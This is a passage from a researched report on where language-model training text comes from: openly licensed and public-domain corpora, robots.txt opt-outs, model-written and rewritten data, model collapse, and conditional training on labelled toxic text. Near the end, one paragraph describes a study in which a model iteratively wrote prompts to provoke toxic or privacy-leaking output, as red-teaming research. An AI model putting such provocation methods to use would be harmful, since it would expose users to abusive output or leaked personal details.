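| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| OLMo Twin | 2 trillion | 51.6 | 58.0 |

The Comma model with the shorter training run has the highest average in its group, but only because of the coding tests. Without them it is fifth of six, about one point behind the leaders. Kandpal and colleagues write that it beat comparable models on more than half of the tests, which is true of the three models they single out. Among all six models, it came first on five of the eleven tests.

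Comma is weakest at everyday common sense. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a short description, it scored 62.6 to LLaMA's 76.2. Kandpal and colleagues cite evidence that familiarity with personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports helps on this test, and the Common Pile mostly lacks such text. People who write about their hobbies rarely attach a licence, so the gap may be hard to close.

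The longer run used the same mixture twice, so the model trained on some sources 16 times. Kandpal and colleagues expect that a mixture designed for 2 trillion tokens would have done better.

Comma shows that a developer could have roughly matched the small models of 2023 with openly licensed text alone. But OpenAI was talking about leading models, and Comma is far from being one. Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3 on the same eleven tests.

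### Common Corpus and the German Commons

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger collection of just under 2 trillion tokens, most of it in the public domain. It contains financial and legal documents, digitised books and newspapers, scientific papers, code, Wikipedia and video transcripts. Nine languages have at least 10 billion tokens each.

Langlais and colleagues trained two models on it, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and tested them in many languages. Both did well at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The smaller model scored 77.4 percent, compared with 68.3 percent for the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM. The larger one scored 79.7 percent, almost the same as Google's Gemma 3 1B.

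The other two tests ask which of two options is more plausible, so guessing scores 50 percent. The smaller model scored 50.9 and 53.3 percent, the lowest of the four models in its class. The larger one scored 52.6 and 54.1 percent, while Gemma scored just over 59 on both. Langlais and colleagues describe their models as comparable to others of their size. That is fair for grammar, but their other scores are too close to guessing to show much about the training text.

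They also accepted sources that Kandpal and colleagues rejected, including OpenAlex. In *The German Commons*, Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) began with the German part of Common Corpus and cut it from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion by applying stricter rules on licences and quality. They then added other collections to reach 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources. They counted with GPT-2's tokenizer, which OpenAI made mainly for English and which probably splits German words into more pieces than a German tokenizer would.

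Gienapp and colleagues describe the German Commons as the largest collection of openly licensed German text, but much of it is old. News makes up 47 percent of the tokens, and cultural texts, mostly books, make up 35 percent. The biggest news source is an archive of newspapers from 1671 to 1994. Scientific text makes up about half a percent. Gienapp and colleagues did not train a model on the corpus, so its effect on model capability is unknown.

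### How far repetition stretches the supply

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure the value of repeated text. They trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicted unseen text, was only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

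They summarise the value of a repeated corpus in a formula:

*D′* = *U* + 15*U*(1 − e<sup>−*R*/15</sup>)

*U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and *D′* is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The number 15 comes from fitting the formula to the results. After four passes (*R* = 3), a corpus is worth about 3.7 times its size in fresh text. After 16 passes it is worth about 10.5 times its size, and no amount of repetition can make it worth more than 16 times its size.

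The table applies the formula to the three corpora. All figures are in trillions of tokens.

| Corpus | Unique text | Value after 4 passes | Value after 16 passes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile, filtered | 0.46 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| Common Corpus | 2.0 | 7.4 | 21 | 32 |
| German Commons | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Three passes over Common Corpus would fill a training run as long as Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, with hardly any loss from repetition. The Common Pile would need 13 passes, which would be equivalent to about 4.2 trillion fresh tokens. Matching the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for its larger V4 model would take between 16 and 17 passes over Common Corpus, equivalent to about 21 trillion fresh tokens. Adding the sizes of the corpora together would count some text more than once, because they share sources such as Wikipedia and the StackExchange question-and-answer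 sites.

These calculations apply the formula well outside the range of the experiments it is based on. Muennighoff and colleagues used web text, no more than 178 billion unique tokens in the runs they describe, and models with fewer than 9 billion parameters. In some runs with 44 passes, the models began to get worse partway through training, which the formula did not predict. The formula also assumes that all the text is equally suitable, but Kandpal and colleagues had good reason to use only a quarter of their patents.

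Scarce text is a greater problem for large models. Muennighoff and colleagues found that extra parameters lose their value faster than repeated tokens do, so a developer who is short of text should train a smaller model for longer. Langlais and colleagues say that Common Corpus is only big enough for small models. That seems too modest, since Meta trained its Llama 2 models, including one with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, though by current standards a large model does need more.

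Code could make up part of the difference. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, mixing in Python code could help as much as doubling the amount of text, even on tests of ordinary language. Openly licensed code is plentiful, and most of what Kandpal and colleagues discarded was code.

### Web text against curated text

Even enough openly licensed text might be worse for training than the web. "The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM" (2023) reported that models trained only on RefinedWeb, a filtered web corpus, did better than models trained on The Pile, which combines 22 sources. This challenged the belief that a good model needs books, papers and other hand-picked material.

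Later evidence mostly supports the Falcon team. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. Training on FineWeb, a well-filtered web corpus, gave an average score of 43.7, compared with 40.8 for the Comma mixture, 39.6 for The Pile and 37.6 for Common Corpus. Common Corpus was at a disadvantage because the tests were in English and much of the corpus is not. Li and colleagues had similarly found that adding Wikipedia and books to their best web text made their models slightly worse.

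On school science questions, the model trained on the Comma mixture did as well as the one trained on FineWeb, and it did slightly better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Like the larger Comma models, it trailed most on everyday common sense, scoring 8.3 points lower on HellaSwag.

The gap on MMLU may be wider in longer runs. The longer-trained Comma scored 49.8, while the 7-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained mostly on DCLM-Baseline scored 64 with 30 percent more training tokens. The two teams used different training recipes and may have set up the test differently, but that is unlikely to explain all of the 14-point gap. LLaMA and Llama 2 are therefore rather weak baselines, because developers have since become much better at selecting web text.

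The Falcon comparison tested whether developers gain anything by adding curated sources, but a critic who objects to the use of text without permission wants to know how much performance developers would lose by training without that text. The Pile does not answer that question either, because it included unlicensed books. For small models, the best estimate so far is a loss of about three points on a set of general tests, which some developers might accept and others would not.

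### Apertus, and what silence means

Some developers leave out only text whose owners have objected, rather than requiring permission for everything they use. The largest test of this approach is reported in *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which introduces two models from a group of Swiss universities and their supercomputing centre. The models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, all from the web.

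The team relied on robots.txt, a file that specifies which of a website's pages crawlers may visit. If a site's file blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, the team removed that site's pages from older crawls as well. The older crawls needed this filtering because few sites blocked AI crawlers when most of the text was collected. The team also trained the models with a method called Goldfish, which leaves some tokens out of the scoring so that a model is never trained to predict every token in a passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this largely stopped the models from reproducing passages, even ones that they had been trained on 128 times.

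A developer who trains only on openly licensed text needs the owner's permission to use a page, while one who honours opt-outs can use any page whose owner hasn't refused. Most owners have done neither, which is why Apertus, which honours opt-outs, could draw on 15 trillion tokens while openly licensed corpora have at most 2 trillion.

The absence of an opt-out is poor evidence of consent. The person who wrote a comment on a forum can't edit the forum's robots.txt, and nobody can add an objection to a site that closed years ago. An author who blocks crawlers on her own site has no control over copies elsewhere. Owners also object outside robots.txt. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that sites had fully blocked crawling for 5 percent of C4, while terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent. A developer who follows only robots.txt therefore misses most stated objections.

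Honouring these opt-outs seems to reduce capability only slightly. A study led by Fan, who also worked on Apertus, compared small models trained with and without text from sites that had opted out by January 2025. Excluding that text hardly affected the models' general knowledge, but excluding major publishers' text lowered their results in biomedicine. The loss could grow if more sites opt out.

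Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe Apertus as the strongest fully open model of its size on multilingual tests. Among the fully open models that Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) compared with their own in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Apertus 70B came first in German. Olmo 3 did better in English, although it has only 32 billion parameters. The comparison does not isolate the effect of opt-outs, because about 40 percent of Apertus's training text is in languages other than English.

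Droste and colleagues' own model, Soofi S, was trained on about 27 trillion tokens and scored higher than both, by 5.9 points over Apertus in German and 1.5 over Olmo 3 in English. They disclose contamination in some of the training text derived from tests, so these leads warrant some caution. Soofi S comes from a separate German consortium, and its training text is not limited to writing whose owners gave permission. About half of the text for its first training phase comes from Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's Common Crawl dataset. The German Commons is one of many other sources.

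Soofi S shows how a developer can buy permission. Its creators licensed the archives of 916 German newspapers and trade journals from 2010 to 2025, about 58 billion words of the kind of modern text that the German Commons lacks. But permission can conflict with openness, because the creators can't publish these articles for outsiders to inspect or reuse. The FlexOlmo method offers an alternative to buying a copy by letting owners contribute to a model without handing over their text.

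### Old books and old prejudices

Permission to use a text doesn't change what it contains. Public domain books tend to be old, since in most cases the copyright has to expire first, and many of them routinely express contempt for women, colonised peoples or religious minorities.

Langlais and colleagues expected this problem. They built Celadon, a classifier that detects toxic text in several languages, and used it to filter their historical collections. This has the same difficulties as filtering scraped text, since a pamphlet against slavery may quote the same insults as one in favour of it. They trained Celadon on 2 million examples that another model had labelled, so its classifications partly reflect how that model labelled toxicity.

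Gienapp and colleagues ran the same classifier on about 385,000 paragraphs of the German Commons and concluded that it contained very little harmful content. On average, 95 percent of paragraphs scored 0 in each category, and none scored above 3 on a scale the researchers describe as running to 7. About 5 percent scored 2 or 3 for race or origin. The classifier judges single paragraphs, so it would miss the kind of diffuse bias Dodge and colleagues measured in C4. Gienapp and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus leans towards the past and probably towards a Western Protestant outlook.

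How much this matters depends on the mix of sources. Historical books and newspapers dominate the German Commons, but the main book collections from before 1929 make up only about 2 percent of Comma's training data. Modern scientific papers, wikis and forum posts carry fewer old prejudices but have other faults. For example, most Wikipedia contributors are men.

Kandpal and colleagues report no tests of Comma for stereotypes or abusive output, and Langlais and colleagues tested only grammar and common sense. So neither paper shows whether training on licensed text reduces stereotypes or abuse in a model's output.

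### Open licences and opt-outs on the five tests

There is enough openly licensed text for a training run as long as Olmo 3's, if the developer accepts the looser licence checks and historical slant of Common Corpus. There isn't enough for the largest runs, and most languages have much less of it than English or German. The supply is growing, however. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, according to Kandpal and colleagues. The opt-out approach already supplies 15 trillion tokens.

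Checking licences takes modest effort because one check can cover a great deal of text. The filtered Common Pile averages about 15 billion tokens per source, some 35 times as much as a hand-picked dataset in ROOTS. Paying for everything else would be expensive. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that compensating the people who wrote a model's training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. Applying opt-outs is much cheaper, since software can read robots.txt files and delete the pages of sites that object.

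Training only on licensed text led to a small but real loss of capability in matched trials, and no permission-only model in these projects has more than 7 billion parameters. Apertus shows that a developer can train a model ten times that size while honouring opt-outs.

Both approaches address the complaint about consent, to different degrees. Many people chose open licences before language models existed, and Kandpal and colleagues concede that an open licence doesn't prove the copyright owner had model training in mind. Some licences, such as Wikipedia's, also require users to credit the author, which a model that blends millions of texts can't easily do. Even so, choosing to let anyone reuse a text for any purpose is much closer to consent than failing to block a crawler.

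The Common Pile is fairly independent of unlicensed web text. Pages from Common Crawl make up about 9 percent of the Comma mixture, all from sites that Kandpal and colleagues checked. They also excluded text written by language models. But they removed the noisiest pages with the quality classifier from *DataComp-LM*, and transcribed the videos with OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, which was trained on audio from the web. Common Corpus depends more on web-trained models, because Langlais and colleagues corrected scanning errors with a version of Llama 3 that sometimes rewrites badly damaged passages. Apertus is not independent at all, since its entire pretraining corpus comes from the web.

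## Text written or rewritten by models

There isn't enough openly licensed text for the longest training runs, but developers can have a language model write more. Synthetic text is training text that a model has written, either from a prompt or by rewriting an existing document. Developers already produce trillions of tokens of it. However, most of it starts from scraped pages, and the models that write it were also trained on scraped pages.

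### Writing from prompts

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, made synthetic textbooks in a typical way. They sampled keywords from Common Crawl to cover a wide range of topics, then asked a model for textbook chapters on each topic, with definitions, examples and exercises. They varied the intended reader to get different versions. The model wrote the chapters from what it had learned in its own training.

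Microsoft's phi-1.5 made training on model-written text well known in 2023. It had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained mostly on synthetic textbooks, yet it matched the scores of much larger models, according to *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French company Pleias. Microsoft put curated web text back into the training data for later phi models.

Cosmopedia is an open dataset of the same kind. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company DatologyAI, describes it as over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the model Mixtral 8x7B. The latest version has about 27 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Generating text from memory takes a lot of compute because it usually requires a large model that has learned the subject. Even then, the text can contain made-up facts.

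### Rewriting existing pages

A small model is enough for rewriting a web page, because it can take the facts from the page. In "Rephrasing the Web" (2024), Pratyush Maini and colleagues asked a model to restate web pages, for example as questions and answers. They trained models on the rewritten and original text together, and reported that pretraining was more than three times as fast.

Nvidia extended the method in Nemotron-CC. It used a classifier to find good web pages, then used five prompts to have a model rewrite them as questions and answers, a textbook-like passage, a shorter version, a Wikipedia-style paraphrase, and a list of facts. The text rewritten from the best pages alone comes to 1.5 trillion tokens.

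A small trial in *BeyondWeb* suggests why rewriting existing text can replace having a model write new text from memory. Models trained half on web text and half on plain summaries of it scored about 47 percent, almost the same as models trained half on Cosmopedia. Models trained only on web text scored 45.5 percent. Much of the benefit of synthetic textbooks may therefore come from their denser information.

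### DatologyAI's results

DatologyAI's own method, also called BeyondWeb, rewrites good web pages in many formats and styles. The company compared it with RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus, and with three synthetic datasets: Cosmopedia, the best part of Nemotron-CC's synthetic text, and a set of questions and answers made with the method from "Rephrasing the Web". The synthetic runs took 40 percent of their tokens from the synthetic dataset and the rest from web text. The table shows average accuracy on 14 benchmarks, in percent.

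| Training text | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens | 8 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama only | 50.7 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| With questions and answers | 52.5 | 55.3 | 58.4 |
| With Cosmopedia | 52.2 | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| With Nemotron-CC's synthetic text | 54.3 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| With BeyondWeb | 57.4 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

At 8 billion parameters, the BeyondWeb model scored 5.1 points higher than the Cosmopedia model and 2.6 points higher than the Nemotron-CC model. After 23.2 billion training tokens, it matched the accuracy that the RedPajama model reached after 180 billion, a 7.7-fold increase in training speed. The 3-billion-parameter BeyondWeb model also beat the 8-billion-parameter Cosmopedia model after the same number of tokens.

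DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in these results. Some of its choices also favoured BeyondWeb. RedPajama is a weak baseline because it has had little filtering. Cosmopedia is so small that the company had to repeat it, nearly three times in the 180-billion-token runs and about 15 times in the longest one. BeyondWeb started from a selection of DCLM, the better-filtered corpus from *DataComp-LM*, while the question-and-answer dataset started from RedPajama. The difference in source pages probably accounts for little of BeyondWeb's lead, since better pages raised accuracy only from 48.6 to 49.2 percent in another of the company's trials.

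### What independent studies found

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), most of them at Hugging Face, tested many kinds of rewriting under the same conditions in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. DCLM scored 13.77, slightly more than Nemotron-CC's synthetic text (13.54) and much more than Cosmopedia (10.33). Part of the advantage of synthetic text in DatologyAI's table may therefore come from the choice of RedPajama as the baseline.

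Niklaus and colleagues took only two simple prompts from DatologyAI's BeyondWeb paper, one asking a model to continue a page and the other to summarise it, so this was not a replication of BeyondWeb. Neither prompt did better than DCLM.

But they did find other prompts that beat good web text. Their best model, trained on original web text and pages rewritten as tables, scored 17.18. Rewriting also made poor pages useful. A model trained half on good pages and half on rewritten poor ones scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for one trained on good pages alone. Developers might be able to use some of the pages that quality filters now discard.

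The gains were uneven. In one comparison, rewriting pages as tables raised scores on a reading comprehension test by 18.7 points but lowered them on HellaSwag, the common-sense test on which Comma was also weak. Niklaus and colleagues caution that rewritten text may help partly because its format resembles that of the tests.

Rewritten text also worked better as a supplement than as a replacement. Niklaus and colleagues tried four formats of their own: mathematics problems, lists of common questions, tables and tutorials. Only the mathematics problems beat DCLM when they trained on rewritten text alone, but all four formats beat it when half of the training text was original web pages.

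Kang and colleagues, a team led by researchers at Meta, reached a similar conclusion after training over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Models learned no faster from rewritten text alone than from unfiltered Common Crawl text, and training on model-written textbooks alone gave notably worse results. But in longer runs, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds crawled text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on crawled text alone.

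Kang and colleagues found that about 30 percent rewritten text worked best, while Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores with 60 to 80 percent. The results may differ because Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted varied human text, whereas Niklaus and colleagues measured test scores.

### Faster learning or a higher final level

Even if a model learns 7.7 times as fast from rewritten text, one trained on web text might eventually catch up. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, call a gain "acceleration" if a model reaches the same level sooner, and "advancement" if the best level it can reach goes up. A formula that Kang and colleagues fitted to their results helps to show the difference:

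*L* = *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> + *E*

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Kang and colleagues estimated the other values separately for each kind of training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. Acceleration reduces the middle term, which shrinks towards zero anyway as *D* grows, while advancement lowers *E*.

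Wang and colleagues argue that better text selection can raise a model's final performance only if the usual training text differs from what the developer tests the model on. If their distributions match, ordinary training already minimises the test loss, so with enough data no other selection can do better.

Wang and colleagues trained small models on text from several sources, mixed either in equal shares or in proportions chosen by one of five optimisation methods. When the test text was mixed in equal shares too, one method was well ahead partway through training, but by the end all five were about level with equal shares. The researchers then left Common Crawl text out of the training data and used it as the test. All five methods kept a large lead to the end, with a perplexity of 40 to 41 compared with 49 for equal shares.

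Wang and colleagues did not test rewritten text, but their argument suggests that it should help when it makes the training data more like the benchmark. DatologyAI estimates that under 4 percent of RedPajama is conversational, while many benchmarks consist of questions. Rewriting pages as questions and answers reduces that difference, so it could permanently raise scores on those benchmarks, though it is less likely to make a model permanently better at predicting ordinary web pages.

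Some evidence suggests that the gain lasts. In DatologyAI's longest run, BeyondWeb was 6.7 points ahead of RedPajama after a trillion tokens, and the lead was still growing. Kang and colleagues estimated a lower *E* for most kinds of synthetic text and mixtures than for crawled text alone. But they extrapolated *E* from models with at most 3 billion parameters, trained on at most 200 billion tokens, and their projections for larger models are less favourable to synthetic text. Both teams used web text with little or no filtering as their baseline, so a developer who already filters well may gain less.

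### SYNTH, a corpus made from Wikipedia

Pleias, the company behind Common Corpus, tried to train models almost entirely on generated text. *SYNTH* (2025), which announced the corpus of the same name, says the project began with 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's contributors consider vital for any encyclopedia. Pleias added about 8,700 articles on specialised subjects such as law and medicine, and some cookery pages from Wikibooks. The corpus has almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages and is about 80 percent English.

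Pleias made 100 questions from each passage. One model writes each question to fit randomly chosen constraints, such as the language, the difficulty and the kind of person asking. Another model receives the question, the passage and a related passage, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. About a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious reply, because otherwise a model trained on the corpus would learn that every question has a confident answer. Other parts of the corpus cover arithmetic, editing and creative writing.

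Pleias trained four models on SYNTH. The smallest has 56 million parameters, and the largest has 13 billion, of which about 1 billion are active for each token. *It's All Training* reports that Pleias's models trailed Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B by 4.7 points on multiple-choice tests and by 0.7 points on open-ended ones. Pleias trained each model on at most 200 billion tokens, while Alibaba used about 36 trillion.

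To isolate the effect of the text, Pleias also trained copies of its 600-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs. Even after further training in answering questions, these scored 16 to 17 points lower than the SYNTH model on multiple-choice tests. But SYNTH scored lowest of the four synthetic datasets that Niklaus and colleagues tested, at 10.03 compared with 13.77 for DCLM, a general web corpus. The two results may be compatible, because Pleias did not compare SYNTH with a corpus like DCLM, and Niklaus and colleagues used shorter runs and different tests. Still, it is doubtful that SYNTH is better than well-filtered web text.

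The choice of articles also limits the facts a model can learn. When Pleias asked its largest model about 500 subjects from the source articles, 82 percent of its checkable claims were correct. For 600 other Wikipedia subjects, the model declined to answer 67 percent of the time, and 62 percent of its checkable claims were correct. A web-trained model with about as many active parameters declined 7 percent of the time, and 81 percent of its claims were correct.

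Other developers combine SYNTH with web text. *Nautile-370M* (2026), a report on a small reasoning model, describes training on about 350 billion tokens of web text and then about 250 billion tokens of SYNTH, so roughly 40 percent of the main training text was synthetic. The synthetic share is harder to estimate for models like Soofi S, because one of Soofi S's main sources, Nemotron-CC, contains both original and rewritten pages.

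### How a teacher model passes on its slant

The model that writes the training text is often called the teacher. When a teacher generates text without a source document, both the content and the wording come from the teacher, so its textbooks may repeat, in clear and authoritative prose, any prejudice it has learned.

Rewriting existing text limits a model's choice of facts, but the model can still change the dialect. One of Kang and colleagues' prompts asked for clear, well-structured English in the style of Wikipedia, which would presumably turn a page in African American English into standard English. C4's word-list filter deleted many such pages, whereas this prompt would keep their subject matter but lose the dialect. An audit that only counted topics would not detect that loss.

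Teacher models also tend to produce repetitive text. Niklaus and colleagues asked several models to rewrite pages as mathematics problems. Of 10,000 texts by Alibaba's Qwen 3, 7,619 began with "Problem:". Hugging Face's SmolLM2 wrote far more varied text that was better for training, although in a smaller sample only 68 percent of its problems came with a complete solution. Pleias found that a large model given a rotating set of instructions still produced a narrow range of questions, so Pleias chose the constraints at random.

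DatologyAI, Pleias, Niklaus and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues report no tests of stereotypes, abusive output or dialect coverage in the models they trained. Kang and colleagues warn that synthetic text may amplify a teacher model's biases, but they did not audit for this. Pleias had software rate the text of SYNTH, which tied with Wikipedia for the best safety scores. Those scores describe the corpus rather than models trained on it, and C4 showed that polite text can still carry a bias. These studies don't establish whether synthetic text reduces the harms or makes them worse. A developer could ask the teacher to leave out insults or private details, and some developers have rewritten harmful pages for safety, but neither method would restore a missing dialect.

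### Model collapse

Model collapse happens when errors build up as each new model is trained on the previous one's output. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and used it to generate a replacement dataset. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations. The models got worse, and rare content tended to disappear first. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original text in each round.

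Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the problem comes from throwing the old text away. They trained successive small models on short stories. The models got worse when each one's output replaced the previous training text, but they did not collapse when the researchers added the output to all the earlier text, including the original stories.

The second version is closer to what developers do, since they can keep old crawls. But adding real text may not always be enough. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small model collapsed even though as little as 1 percent of its training text was synthetic. In their own experiments, rewritten text caused no such decline, but generated textbooks raised the loss much as research on collapse predicts, especially in short runs. They tested only one generation, so they could not observe errors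 building up.

Careful selection may also help. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) proves for a simple classifier that discarding bad examples can keep training stable where using every example would lead to collapse. Experiments with images support this, but the paper did not test language model pretraining. Bad examples in ordinary prose are also harder to recognise than wrong labels on pictures.

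Collapse matters to critics of filtering even if average test scores hold up. Minority dialects and small languages are rare in most corpora, so they are likely to be lost early if rare content disappears first.

### Supply, cost and dependence on the web

There is enough synthetic text in English to pretrain a model, since four passes over the text rewritten from Nemotron-CC's best pages would provide about as many tokens as Olmo 3's training run used. Synthetic text covers other languages less well. The non-English part of SYNTH is mostly in a few European languages, and Pleias chose SYNTH's source articles from the English Wikipedia.

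The computation required depends mainly on the size of the teacher model. Niklaus and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher to produce 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 processor-hours. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take about 450,000 processor-hours, or 11 percent of the processor-hours that Reflection used to pretrain Beam, though on older chips. Another project they cite used a 70-billion-parameter teacher, and at its rate the same number of tokens would take almost 14 million processor-hours. But large teachers seem unnecessary for rewriting. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit beyond 1 billion parameters with most prompts, DatologyAI found little beyond 3 billion, and Kang and colleagues found none beyond 8 billion.

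Training on a mixture of rewritten and web text produces capable models, at least up to 8 billion parameters. But the mixture still needs text written by people, and a developer who gets that text from Common Crawl still depends on scraping.

Model-written text is weakest as a replacement on independence from web-scraped data. Nemotron-CC and BeyondWeb both rewrite scraped pages, so a writer who never agreed to the use of her page has the same complaint after a model has paraphrased it. SYNTH has openly licensed sources, but Pleias built the model that writes its questions from Google's Gemma 3 and trained both of its teacher models on examples from a leading language model. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) raised this problem about the synthetic text used to train earlier Pleias models, arguing that its use could be seen as "a form of copyright laundering" if the models that wrote it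 had learned from unlicensed data.

A teacher can also add knowledge from its own training. DatologyAI gave a model part of each web page and asked it to continue the text. Models trained on the partial pages and the continuations did as well as models trained on the full pages. *BeyondWeb* notes that the teacher had seen far more text than the experiment allowed for and may have drawn on it.

A developer could reduce this dependence by using a teacher that had learned only from openly licensed text. Rewriting doesn't require a large model, so one the size of Comma might be good enough after some training in following instructions. A developer could also do without an outside teacher. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on the relations between documents in the pretraining corpus, then uses it to write new ones. With an openly licensed corpus,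 this would in principle avoid scraped text at every step. The new text could still only build on what that corpus contains, and openly licensed text contains little about the everyday subjects where Comma was weakest.

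## Keeping harmful text but labelling it during training

Developers who worry about abusive text usually delete it. In conditional training they keep it, but software first labels each passage as desirable or undesirable. The model learns to write both kinds of text, and developers prompt it for the desirable kind when they use it. Conditional training replaces filtering but still relies on scraped text, so it can address complaints about what filters remove but not objections to collecting the text.

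Rogers reports that during the 2021 dispute, Goldberg and the machine learning researcher Jacob Buckman each similarly proposed using hate speech and slurs to teach a model what to avoid, instead of trying to remove them all.

### How the labels work

A classifier scores each passage, and the developer chooses a threshold that separates good passages from bad ones. During training, the model sees the label before the passage and minimises

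*L* = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *c*)

where *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the token at position *t*, the tokens before it are the earlier text, and *c* is the label. Ordinary pretraining minimises the same loss without *c*.

Suppose a forum post reads "The bus was late again. The driver is an idiot." The classifier labels the first sentence *good* and the second *bad*. During training, the model predicts the word after "The driver is an" given the label *bad*.

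Suppose that 100 sentences in the corpus begin with "The driver is an", and 10 of them end in "idiot". Without labels, the loss is lowest when the model gives "idiot" a probability of 10 percent, so it will insult the driver about one time in ten. With labels, the result depends on the classifier. Suppose it labels 10 sentences *bad*, of which 8 are insults and 2 are harmless, and labels the other 90 *good*, including the 2 insults it missed. The best probability for "idiot" is then 8 in 10 after *bad* and 2 in 90 after *good*. If the developer puts *good* in front of every request, insults fall from 10 percent to about 2 percent, and those that remain are due to the insults the classifier missed. Real models also generalise from other sentences, so their probabilities would not match these counts exactly.

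### What a model loses when developers delete toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, give a reason for keeping bad text. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and The Pile. For one set of experiments, they scored every document with the toxicity classifier Perspective and deleted those above a threshold.

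Models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were also the worst at recognising toxicity, even after further training on labelled examples. Deleting 5 percent of C4 also lowered question-answering scores by 0.7 percent on average, and deleting 39 percent lowered them by 2.7 percent.

The models' abilities depended on the kind of text they were trained on as well as the amount. Longpre and colleagues point out that the models may have lost ability because they had less text, but when they deleted the *least* toxic 8 percent of C4 instead, question answering improved by 1.7 percent, and the model recognised toxicity better than any other on every test.

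Text that a classifier flags as toxic is often well written, so a developer who filters it out may also remove novels. Of the sources in The Pile, books had the most profanity and sexual content but also scored high on quality. Leaving them out made a model's output less toxic but lowered its question-answering scores by 2.7 percent.

### The first comparison of methods

Conditional training as a way of handling harmful pretraining text goes back to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). Other researchers had already used labels to control a model's style, and Korbak and colleagues cite one such paper co-written by Goldberg.

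Korbak and colleagues compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives that use a score for each passage. Conditional training puts a label before every sentence or line of code. Filtering deletes documents with a low average score and repeats the others to keep the total number of tokens the same. Unlikelihood training keeps the bad passages but trains the model to give their words a low probability. The other two methods come from reinforcement learning and give better passages more weight. One bases the weight on the score itself, and the other on how the score compares with the one the model predicted.

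"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" tested each method on three tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal details such as names and phone numbers, and writing Python code that follows the official style guide. Each model had 124 million parameters and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens, from The Pile for the first two tasks and from GitHub for the third.

Conditional training gave the best overall balance between avoiding bad output and keeping the model's abilities. In 4,096 samples generated without a prompt, the average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011. The model was also slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering also greatly reduced bad output and beat conditional training on code style, but it reduced the model's abilities more on two of the three tasks. Conditional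 training did less well at writing code that worked.

Using labels from the start of training helped. A model trained with labels throughout produced 1.3 personal details per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 for a model trained with labels only in the second half. Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is better for a model never to learn unwanted behaviour than to learn it and then try to unlearn it.

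They also had another language model write prompts designed to provoke bad answers and improve those prompts over ten rounds. The conditionally trained model resisted them much better than the ordinary one on toxicity and personal details. But its answers kept getting worse each round, with no sign of levelling off, so a determined user could probably still get it to give bad answers.

One weakness of this study is that the same classifier labelled the training text and graded the output. If it fails to flag a certain kind of insult, the model can learn to treat such insults as good text, and the grade will not show this. The other weakness is the study's small scale. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has about 1,800 times as many tokens as Korbak and colleagues used, and a model with 124 million parameters can do very little that people now expect of a language model.

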